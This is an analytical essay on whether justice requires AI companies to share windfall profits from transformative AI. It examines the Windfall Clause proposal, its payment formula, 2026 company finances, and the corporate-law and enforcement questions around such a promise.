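# Justice-based arguments for sharing windfall profits from transformative AI

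## What an AI windfall is and what it means to have a claim on it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and if one succeeds, its shareholders may collect more money than the owners of any business before them. Since 2020, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed ways to share that money with everyone else, including company funds, public ownership of shares and binding promises to donate. Some want to share it mainly because of the good it could do, while others hold that the public has a right to part of it, which is a stronger claim and harder to prove.

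Such money is usually called windfall profits, meaning annual profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any windfall. As a rough threshold for heavy obligations, they suggested annual profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. A share works better than a dollar sum because a profit that looks enormous today might look modest in a much larger economy. They found no company in history that had reached 1%. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made about 0.06% of gross world product that year, and only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, exceeded 0.1%.

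"Windfall" here refers only to the size of the profits. Unlike the everyday word, it doesn't imply that the money came by luck, so it leaves open whether the owners earned it.

### Why the profits might go to a few firms

A company's income goes partly to its workers and partly to its owners, and automation can shift the balance towards the owners. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and automated work, which is roughly how readily businesses replace one with the other when their relative cost changes. If the elasticity is below 1, businesses still need people to work alongside machines, and wages rise even as automation spreads. If it is above 1, businesses can move away from human work, and the share of income going to wages falls. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI could push the elasticity above 1, since most AI researchers expect machines to be able to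 do nearly all human work eventually. Because relatively few people own most of the capital, a larger share for owners would, other things equal, mean more inequality.

Labour's share of nonfarm business income in the United States fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell again to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), down from 63.9% in early 2000. The share was already between about 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed and AI cannot explain all of it. The latest fall is what the theory predicts, but it looks much like the earlier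 decline, which had other causes.

A falling labour share enriches owners in general. For one company to earn a windfall, profits must also be concentrated, and economies of scale could concentrate them. Digital businesses often have high fixed costs and low costs for each extra customer, so the biggest firm can undercut the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI could become a natural global oligopoly, an industry that tends towards one or a few dominant firms unless somebody intervenes.

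AI fits this pattern less neatly than older software did, because answering each customer's request takes expensive computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue, according to its stock-market filing (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The same filing lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Such costs reduce profits now, but they also keep out newcomers that cannot raise comparable sums, which is another way an oligopoly can form.

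The generality of AI systems could concentrate the money further. A company whose system can apply what it learns in one field to another has a reason to keep many kinds of data and many tasks in-house, and large companies already working in several fields gain most from doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues note that if skills did not transfer well, AI might instead produce separate monopolies in different industries. Systems that learn from less data, or strict privacy law, would also weaken the advantage of size. O'Keefe and colleagues describe economists as far from agreement on the whole question.

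What has happened since partly supports both sides. A handful of companies lead, but they have been cutting prices to win each other's customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes Google taking market share and Amazon releasing its first open model. This kind of competition passes much of AI's value to its users. If the rivalry lasts, AI could transform the economy without anyone earning a windfall.

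### How far off a windfall is

In April, the International Monetary Fund forecast world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026). Its October forecast is above $128 trillion (Voronoi, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy*, 2026), which puts a 1% threshold at about $1.28 trillion. Both totals convert currencies at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the April figure to $222.8 trillion and the threshold to $2.2 trillion, so a promise tied to gross world product needs to specify the measure.

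Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was roughly $50 billion. Companies usually annualize revenue by extending a short period's revenue to twelve months, but OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The two companies' figures are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

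| | Amount per year | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall threshold | $1,280 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic's operating profit, at its second-quarter rate | $3.9 billion | 0.003% |

The two companies' combined revenue is less than a tenth of the profit that one company would need to reach the windfall threshold. Neither made an operating profit in the third quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and a full year at that rate would come to about 0.3% of the threshold.

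Anyone who promises or claims a share of AI profits will have to say which measure of profit they mean. Anthropic's third-quarter result was a profit of roughly $2.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, or a net loss of $23.3 billion, depending on the measure. The profit figure is based on its 15% adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss comes mostly from an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. Such charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

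The gap is large, but growth has been fast enough that it may not be permanent. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier. At a 15% margin, the company would need about $8.5 trillion in annual revenue to reach the threshold, which is about 125 times its present rate and nearly 7% of world output. If its revenue kept growing by 47% every quarter, as it did in the third, it would get there in a little over three years. But growth is too uneven to treat this as a forecast. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 144% the quarter before, and OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved between the end of September and the end of November.

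Investors seem to think a windfall is possible but unlikely, or else distant. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is not much more than one year of profit at the threshold. A company sure to earn such profits every year would be worth many times as much.

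### Doing good, being generous and paying a debt

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists the aims people have in mind when they talk about sharing AI profits widely. Sharing would raise well-being, keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, ease the burden of lost jobs and smooth a rapid transition. It would also let companies demonstrate their good intentions, and it would compensate people for the labour and creativity behind AI, including training data that embodies centuries of human effort. Of these aims, only compensation is plainly a matter of giving people what they are owed.

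An entitlement is a claim of justice that belongs to a particular person or group, and failing to meet it wrongs them. Beneficence is a duty to help others that leaves the giver free to choose whom to help, how and how much. Suppose Ana has to repay $200 to her neighbour today, and she meets a volunteer collecting for a food bank. The money would do more good at the food bank, because its clients are hungry and her neighbour is comfortably off, but she must still repay her neighbour, who is entitled to it. The volunteer is appealing to beneficence and has no complaint if Ana gives $20 of her own or donates to a hospice instead. If she never helped anyone, she would fail in a duty, but no particular person could say she had kept what was theirs.

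"It would do good", "it would be generous" and "it is owed" are therefore separate reasons for a payment, and one can apply without the others. The good a payment does depends on its results, whoever makes it. Generosity depends on the giver, and it assumes that the money is the giver's own. Ana cannot be generous to the food bank with her neighbour's $200. Likewise, if part of an AI windfall already belonged to other people, a company would not be generous in donating that part to causes of its own choosing.

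O'Keefe and colleagues argue mostly from consequences. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, extreme inequality may bring unrest, and a few shareholders with immense wealth could acquire lasting power over everyone else. They add that sharing profits would also benefit the companies, for example by making recruitment easier and lowering the risk that governments will seize their assets. Someone could accept all of this and still think that nobody would have a complaint if a company kept its profits. They also cite the view of many moral philosophers that inequality is bad in itself, which sounds like a claim about justice. But even if a more equal world would be better, it takes a further argument to show that a particular company owes something to particular people.

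Executives have been no clearer about whether anyone is owed a share of the windfall. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be "a failure" if a handful of West Coast companies captured most of the value of AI. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach "all of humanity, ideally".

Whether a windfall should be shared because of the results or because people are owed a share affects who should get the money and when the case for sharing fails. If the case rests on results, each dollar should go where it helps most, and the case lapses if sharing weakens the incentive to produce so badly that everyone ends up worse off. A debt remains even if someone finds a better use for the money. It also does not depend on need, so if everyone has an equal claim, the rich have one too. Entitlement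 is therefore not simply a stronger form of the case for helping the poor, and some people who favour redistribution may not like its implications.

### Four grounds and five questions

Arguments that justice requires sharing an AI windfall rest on four grounds. The first is common ownership or inheritance. On this view, AI companies profit from something that belongs to everybody, such as the knowledge earlier generations left, and should pay for its use. The second is luck, since chance will decide much of the outcome of the AI race and, on this view, the winner has no right to keep everything chance brings. The third is desert, which would entitle people who helped make AI possible to part of what it earns. The fourth is imposed risk, which concerns what companies owe the people they endanger without consent.

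Each ground has to yield answers to the same five questions.

1. Who is owed?
2. How much?
3. By whom?
4. Who can enforce the claim?
5. Who decides how to spend the money?

Ana's loan answers all of these questions: her neighbour, $200, Ana, the neighbour with the help of a court, and the neighbour again. With AI, every answer is open to dispute. The people with a claim might be everyone alive, only those whose work went into the training data, or only those the technology endangers. A national tax would not reach most of them, because taxes chiefly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues observe.

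The 1% threshold offers limited guidance on how much a company owes. It marks the point where a company's promise to share starts to bind in earnest, but none of the four grounds implies that a debt begins there. A company that owes something for the use of inherited knowledge might owe it from the first dollar of profit. One that owes something for exposing people to danger might owe it while it is still losing money, as OpenAI is now. The sums per person are also smaller than the word "windfall" suggests. If a company at the threshold divided its entire annual profit equally among the world's roughly eight billion people, each would get about $155.

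It is also hard to say who would owe a share of the windfall. Anthropic's spending commitments mean that much of its revenue will go to the companies that supply its computing. People who bought its shares in November paid a price that already reflected some hope of enormous profits, so part of the gain may have gone to earlier investors before any windfall arrives.

Legal enforceability does not distinguish debts of justice from gifts. If a company signs a contract to donate, a court can enforce what began as generosity, while there may be no court that can enforce a debt of justice. A lender can spend the money she is repaid as she likes. Eight billion people could do the same only if each of them received cash. Otherwise, a government, trust or fund would have to decide for them, and it would need a better justification for doing so than holding the money.

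## The Windfall Clause: a promise to donate extreme profits

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that anyone building superintelligent AI should do so for the common good. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, liked the idea of a binding promise but did little with it at first, because they were unsure whether company directors could lawfully give away so much of their shareholders' money. In *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, O'Keefe recalled taking up the legal question as an intern at Bostrom's centre in 2018. He concluded that directors could, and the report he led in 2020 turned Bostrom's phrase into a proposed contract.

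A company that agrees to the contract is a signatory. The other party is a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. People everywhere are supposed to benefit, but they are not parties to the contract, and only the distributor has a contractual right to be paid.

### Why the promise has to come early

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall. Promising to give away money costs a company little when it will probably never have that money. In a comment on *FHI Report*, the online post that announced the proposal, a reader reasoned that accountants would probably class the promise as a remote liability, which international accounting rules do not require a company to disclose. The promise becomes more expensive as a company's chances improve, and a board that can see the profits coming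 has good reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. They also think people will negotiate better terms before anyone is resentful or immensely rich.

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe gave a more philosophical reason for sharing. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Rawls thought they would choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules that maximised expected welfare. O'Keefe suggested that people who did not know whether they would live in an industrial country or a late-developing one would want economic gains spread more evenly than they are now.

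An early windfall clause reproduces a little of that ignorance, since companies have to decide what the winner should give before they know which of them will win. But the head of a leading AI company knows that the company is far more likely to win than a farmer in Malawi, and nobody asks the farmer to sign. Agreement among the companies might show that the terms are fair to them, but not that the terms are fair to everyone.

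### How much a signatory would owe

A formula called the windfall function sets the payment. It works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit, except that the brackets are shares of gross world product and so grow with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with four rates: 0% on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

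If a company's annual profits equaled 5% of gross world product, it would make $6.4 trillion a year, based on the October forecast of $128 trillion for 2026.

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Profit in the slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | $128 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,152 billion | 1% | $11.5 billion |
| 1% to 5% | $5,120 billion | 20% | $1,024 billion |
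| Total | $6,400 billion | | $1,035.5 billion |

The total is 0.809% of gross world product and 16.2% of the company's profits. Shared equally among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, it comes to about $125 each for the year, or 34 cents a day. The company would keep about $5.4 trillion before tax.

A company in the 20% bracket with profits of *p*% of gross world product owes (0.2*p* − 0.191)% of gross world product. The 0.191 is subtracted because the company pays lower rates on its first slices of profit. The share of profits it gives away therefore starts very low and rises toward 20% without reaching it.

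| Profits as a share of gross world product | Owed per year | Share of profits | Per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11.5 billion | 0.9% | $1.40 |
| 2% | $267.5 billion | 10.5% | $32 |
| 5% | $1,035.5 billion | 16.2% | $125 |
| 10% | $2,315.5 billion | 18.1% | $280 |

All these sums are based on the present size of the world economy. If AI had doubled world output by the time the clause took effect, the sums would double too.

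A company that has just reached the windfall threshold would thus owe $1.40 per person. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately start low. Because the total rises smoothly, a signatory always keeps more by earning more, so it has no reason to hold its profits below some critical point. Small payments in the years before a windfall would give distributors practice while the stakes were low, and would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

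The rates are based on what companies are used to paying. A typical large American company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, and 20% is just below the American corporate tax rate. The rates are sensible if the aim is to get companies to sign and still leave them able to invest. But they do not measure what anybody is owed, and if companies owed this money as a debt, the first $128 billion of profits would not normally be exempt.

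O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be very surprised if this turned out to be the right function. He leaned toward one based on a company's stock-market value, which managers have less reason to understate than profits. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### Which of the motives are about justice

O'Keefe and colleagues first argue that the donated money could compensate people who become unemployable because of AI. If machines outperform people at every productive task, many people may become unemployable through no fault of their own, however willing they are to work or retrain.

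The report does not identify a wrong that would make compensation a matter of justice. When a supermarket opens and the grocer across the road has to close, the grocer loses her living through no fault of her own. Most people would want her to get help, but few would say the supermarket owes her damages. Some philosophers think justice requires correcting for brute luck, meaning fortune a person did not choose to risk, and they could say the grocer has a claim. But her claim would be on everyone who has done better than her, and she would have it whether or not any company earned 1% of gross world product.

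O'Keefe and colleagues also make a more practical argument from blamelessness, noting that people across the political spectrum are more willing to support those who are not at fault. They also describe the payments as a kind of "unemployability insurance" that would help keep people, and therefore societies, stable during the transition. These are arguments about politics and welfare. The clause is clearly incomplete as insurance, because it pays nothing to people who lose their jobs if fierce competition keeps every AI company's profits ordinary.

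O'Keefe and colleagues first argue that extreme inequality is bad in itself, but that alone doesn't show that a company owes anybody money. Most of their other arguments are about inequality's effects, but one also raises a complaint of justice. If a handful of shareholders gained lasting influence over society, they would violate the democratic principle that everyone's views should count equally, and any citizen, rich or poor, could object. Sharing profits does little to address that objection, because the company in the example would still have $5.4 trillion and the AI system that earned it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause leaves control of the technology in private hands, and they leave the question of control for later.

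The third worry concerns poorer countries, which have often developed by manufacturing goods with cheap labour. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the economist Dani Rodrik, who calls new technologies a "double whammy" for them. The technologies favour skills that are scarcer in these countries, and global supply chains make it harder to use unskilled workers instead. If automation also put many people in rich countries out of work, those people would buy fewer imports.

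The loss of welfare could be enormous. Calling it an injustice would require showing that poor countries have a right to the route that richer countries took, or that somebody closed it unfairly, and the report does not try to show either. Rawls's thought experiment might supply the missing argument, because people who did not know where they would be born would be unlikely to accept rules under which most of the world misses out. But by the same reasoning, much of the existing world economy would also be unjust, and the argument gives no particular reason why an AI company should pay.

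O'Keefe and colleagues make their plainest claims about justice almost in passing. Answering the objection that the clause would discourage innovation, they say the public has heavily subsidised AI by funding basic research and educating engineers, so it seems appropriate for the public to recoup some of its investment. In their conclusion, they add that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations along the way. If either claim is right, companies owe part of the windfall to the people who subsidised AI or bore its risks.

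Yet O'Keefe and colleagues also call the clause "supererogatory", meaning that it is good but goes beyond duty. Repaying an investor is a duty, so it can't be supererogatory. They use the word to persuade companies, because they expect a company to get more goodwill from a voluntary donation than from paying a tax of the same size. They are probably right, which gives companies a reason to call the payment a gift even when they owe the money.

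### Who would spend the money

An appendix to the report sketches three possible distributors. One, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics who would fund the projects that raised human welfare most per dollar. Because these managers would control a great deal of money, O'Keefe and colleagues propose rules to limit their power. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An outside body would have a contractual right to sue managers who neglected the fund's purpose.

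The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for people not yet born, and its trustees would owe legal duties to the people they served. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he had worked on the idea with two of its staff. He thought a single trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage, and suggested one for every 100,000 people or so, or about 83,000 trusts.

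The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger and extreme poverty. Teams called pods would each work in one field, for example health or infrastructure. The body overseeing them might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

These schemes would distribute the $1,035.5 billion in the example very differently. The trust could send $125 each to the farmer in Malawi and a banker in Zurich. An expert fund could give about $1,250 to each person in the poorest tenth of the world. It might do more good by preventing malaria, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rated as more cost-effective than cash grants when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. It is hard to see why the banker should get any of the money if it is a gift, but if everyone is owed an equal share, the expert fund would be giving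 away her $125 without asking her.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose four standards for judging a distributor:

- **Effectiveness:** it does as much good as possible with each dollar, or else concentrates on the harms that AI has caused.
- **Accountability:** it has safeguards against corruption and favouritism, such as published reasons for decisions and outside review.
- **Legitimacy:** everyone has some voice in how it spends the money, perhaps by electing its managers or by having the right to challenge them in court.
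- **Firm buy-in:** companies find its terms acceptable, which may mean giving them some influence over the spending.

The standards can conflict, as the report acknowledges. The most effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might not regard a fund that gave them nothing as legitimate. One suggested remedy is to guarantee projects in every country a set amount each year, though this would make the fund somewhat less effective.

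Seeking firms' buy-in by giving them a say in how the money is spent fits awkwardly with any claim that they owe it as a matter of justice. A donor can reasonably ask for a say in how a donation is used, but a firm that owes the money is more like a borrower repaying a loan, who can't reasonably expect to influence how the lender spends it.

### Why directors may be allowed to sign

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware law because more major American corporations have their legal home there than in any other state. Directors there must manage a company in its best interests, but the courts have been lenient about gifts to charity. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to a decision if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that it was good for the company. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill, but it can also be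 substantial. One study cited in the report found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

Delaware courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size. They use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which is 10% of a company's taxable income for the year, as a guide. The only Delaware case to test the limit was *Sullivan v. Hammer* in 1990, about a company paying for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. The parties disagreed over whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The court called the gift reasonable without deciding which figure was right.

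A windfall payment could easily exceed 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. That cost is the size of the payments multiplied by the chance of having to make them, discounted for the wait. They compare the promise to pay in stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year. It would have been absurd for such a small company to pay him that much outright, but nobody in 2005 could count on the shares rising so far.

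*The Windfall Clause* uses a hypothetical company to show how cheap such a promise could be. In 2019, the company had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10% a year, those endless payments have a present value of $64.9 billion, and the 1% chance of owing them brings the expected cost down to $649 million. (All sums are in 2010 dollars.) Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave almost two-thirds of that amount that year.

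### Whether the legal argument still holds in 2026

A windfall is still a long way off. At a 15% margin, Anthropic would need about $8.5 trillion in annual revenue to reach one, or 125 times its present rate. But according to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), officers of the leading companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars.

Nobody knows the real odds, but a 1% chance by 2060 now looks low for a leading AI company. If a board thought its company had a 10% chance of earning 2% of gross world product every year from 2036, a windfall clause would cost the company about $93 billion today, calculated in the same way. No director could dismiss that amount as trivial, since it is 6% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

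So the leading companies can no longer argue that the promise costs next to nothing, but they may not need to. The same 10% chance of a windfall would be worth nearly $900 billion to a company, and the clause would take about a tenth of that. If the odds doubled, both the cost and the value of what the shareholders kept would double. The benefits of signing should grow too, because a company close to a windfall has more to fear from governments that might tax it heavily or seize its assets.

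The payments might look defensible in hindsight. A signatory would give away less than 10% of its profits until those profits passed 1.9% of gross world product. If profits reached 5% of gross world product, it would give away 16.2% of them, which is within the range disputed in *Sullivan v. Hammer*. But that is only one case, about a single museum, and a court might rule differently on a $1 trillion gift that was due again the following year.

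Timing also affects the legal risk of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues say that merely agreeing to a clause would not breach directors' duties unless windfall profits were imminent, and in 2026 they are not. Shareholders would have about three years after the signing to challenge it. A company that signed in 2020 would therefore have been safe from such a challenge by 2023, but a board signing now would have to defend its profit forecast while investors are buying shares in the hope of enormous profits.

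Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm have a further defence because both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside their owners' returns. Their directors do not have to justify a gift purely by what it brings the shareholders. Overall, a board could probably still sign the clause lawfully, though with less room for error than in 2020.

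### Whether any company has signed

No company is known to have signed a windfall clause. AABoyles (2020), in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a major AI company would do so by 2025. The users put the chance at 1%, and the question closed in February 2025 with the answer no.

Anthropic has since come closest, with a different kind of promise. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that in October it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund within the company, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund does not depend on a windfall, because the shares already have value. At November's valuation they would be worth about $75 billion, not far below the $93 billion a windfall clause would cost in the example above. If a company can contemplate a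 gift of that size, expense alone may not explain why no company has signed a windfall clause.

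## Would a windfall promise hold, and would firms make it?

A company that signed a windfall clause today might owe a trillion dollars a year decades from now. Its managers by then would not have negotiated the contract, and would have strong reason to look for a way out of it. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry, and think careful drafting would solve only part of the problem.

### Outspending the other side

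In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected that a company could use its windfall profits to escape the windfall clause. Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published the objection in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion and argued that it would be rational for the company to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The drafters have to work now, when even $10 million would be an extravagant legal budget, so the company could outspend them by a million to one.

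Leike doubted that any legal system had faced such a mismatch. In 1990, McDonald's sued two activists, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, for libel. The activists spent about £30,000 over ten years and lost. McDonald's reportedly spent several million, but even that was less than a thousand times as much.

The $10 trillion figure is too high under the formula that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. In a world economy of $128 trillion, a company with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $1.96 trillion, so escaping one year's payment would be worth at most that much. But a court victory might also free the company from all later payments, and $1.96 trillion is already about 200,000 times the drafters' budget.

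Leike was also comparing what the company would spend in court with what the drafters had spent years earlier. By the time of the lawsuit, the people claiming the money would have nearly $2 trillion at stake. As Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out to him, they too would have reason to spend enormous sums, if they could raise them. The company would still have an advantage because the wording is fixed, so its lawyers can study the clause for decades, while the drafters have to guess what the company will look like.

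O'Keefe replied that the clause should have a small number of recipients, or just one, who would lose a great deal if the company didn't pay. If eight billion people each had a right to $125, hardly any would find it worth hiring a lawyer. He would also make the company pay the recipients' legal fees and turn the promise into a security, like a share or a bond. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help in an ordinary lawsuit, but less against a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges, a danger O'Keefe and colleagues also list.

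The contract is easier to enforce when it has a single well-funded recipient, but then members of the public can't enforce it themselves. If a farmer in Malawi is owed a share, she has to rely on that organisation, which she didn't choose, to bring the case and to refuse a low settlement.

### Moving the profits out of reach

Some loopholes are easy to close. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary, but the clause can cover the whole corporate group. It might pay the profits out to shareholders first, but American law bars a company from paying dividends with money it needs for its debts.

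Selling the AI to a company that has not signed is a harder case, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would make less by selling than by keeping it. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of what it earns, shareholders who keep it get $1 trillion. If they sell it for $2 trillion, the sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes two-thirds of that too and they get $667 billion.

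The argument works only if the price reflects what the AI will earn. Suppose the directors privately think that one research unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, and nobody outside the company agrees. They could sell the unit to another company at a modest price, take payment in that company's shares, and pass those shares on to their own shareholders. The sale would bring in too little to trigger the clause, yet the shareholders would still own part of any future windfall. To challenge the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth and what the directors knew, years before any windfall existed.

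### What an English court would award

American courts traditionally favour promises to charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to enforce a windfall clause even if the distributor gives nothing in return. English law is less favourable, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause, treats the lack of good remedies as the clause's most serious weakness under English law.

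Once a payment is due, the distributor can probably claim it as a debt, without having to prove a loss. Recovery is harder if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling the research unit, because the distributor then has to claim damages. Damages are meant to put the distributor where it would have been if the company had kept its promise, but they cover only losses that both sides could foresee, when they signed, as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. If the loss depends on events that might never have happened, the court estimates their probability but ignores chances it considers speculative.

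The estimate that the promise is worth about $93 billion today assumed a 10% chance of a windfall. A judge who put the chance at 1% would value the loss at $9.3 billion, and one who found the whole idea speculative would award nothing. The directors' best argument that they could lawfully sign the clause was that a windfall was unlikely, and the same argument would reduce the damages the company owed for breaking it.

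The distributor may also struggle to show that it has lost anything. English claimants can generally recover only their own losses, so if the contract has the company pay the public directly, the distributor might get very little in damages. *Beswick v Beswick* (1967) shows both the problem and a way round it. A coal merchant gave his business to his nephew, who promised to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After the merchant died, the nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow sued on behalf of her husband's estate, which had lost nothing, so damages might have been trivial. The House of Lords instead ordered the nephew to pay her what he had promised.

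Such an order is called specific performance. Judges grant it at their discretion, usually when damages would be inadequate, and they might refuse it to a distributor for three reasons. They may think damages are adequate for a promise to pay money. They will not order a company to keep a promise it received nothing for, whereas the nephew had received a coal business. They also will not make a company break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, so an innocent buyer could keep the research unit.

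A company might therefore decide that breaking its promise is cheaper than keeping it, which lawyers call efficient breach. In the example, keeping the promise costs $93 billion. If the company expects a 50% chance of losing in court and damages of $9.3 billion, breaking it has an expected cost of about $4.7 billion plus legal fees. Angry employees, customers and governments would add to that cost, but breaking the promise would still be cheaper unless they added more than $88 billion.

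### Repairing the contract

The easiest fix is for the distributor to give something in return, such as publicising the company's donations, so that a court can at least consider specific performance. The parties could also agree to have a panel of experts value any loss. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and it would know more about its own prospects than any panel member.

A bolder fix would be for both sides to state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the company couldn't later dismiss it as speculation. But a court might treat this statement as a penalty. English judges refuse to enforce a term that punishes a breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party, a test the Supreme Court set in 2015. A judge might see a distributor that had paid almost nothing, was claiming $93 billion and would probably have received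 nothing even if the company had kept its promise. If the judge struck out the statement, the distributor could claim only ordinary damages. The statement might survive because it doesn't set a sum for the company to pay, but no court has ruled on one like it.

Shares look more promising. English courts are willing to order a company to hand over shares that the claimant can't buy elsewhere. If the company issued the distributor a special class of shares on signing, the distributor would already own something and would not have to persuade a judge that a windfall was likely. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also proposes requiring the company to give notice, perhaps only a day's, before it transfers important intellectual property in exchange for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer, which is far easier than undoing it.

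### If the chief executive directs the money

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sharing profits will make the race to build advanced AI less intense. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that sharing profits could intensify the race if the winning company's chief executive chose where the donations went.

Suppose the chief executive of the company from the previous section, which has profits of $6.4 trillion, owns 10% of the shares. A windfall clause would cut her share of the profits from $640 billion to $536 billion, but she would also direct $1,036 billion in donations, some of which would otherwise have gone to the pension funds and other investors who own the rest of the company. She couldn't spend the donations on herself, but she could give them to causes with political influence, and someone who already has $536 billion may care more about influence than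 about another $104 billion. Her rivals would have more to fear from losing to her, since she might fund causes they detest.

This differs slightly from what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, because their distributors are separate from the company. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* replies that no company seems to have set up such a trust and that managers would have a lot of freedom in designing one. Board oversight might not help much, since many technology companies have weak boards.

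The suggested remedy is to name the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. Each chief executive would then care less about which company won. Anyone who thinks the windfall is owed to particular people should want this anyway.

### If investors prefer companies that have not signed

Investors might avoid a company that has promised away part of its future profits, which could let less generous rivals win the race. If the promise cost about 6% of the company's value, as in the $93 billion example, the company might have to sell its shares for about 6% less. That would put it at a disadvantage but probably wouldn't stop it from raising money. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November, a month after it proposed giving 5% of its stock to its fund.

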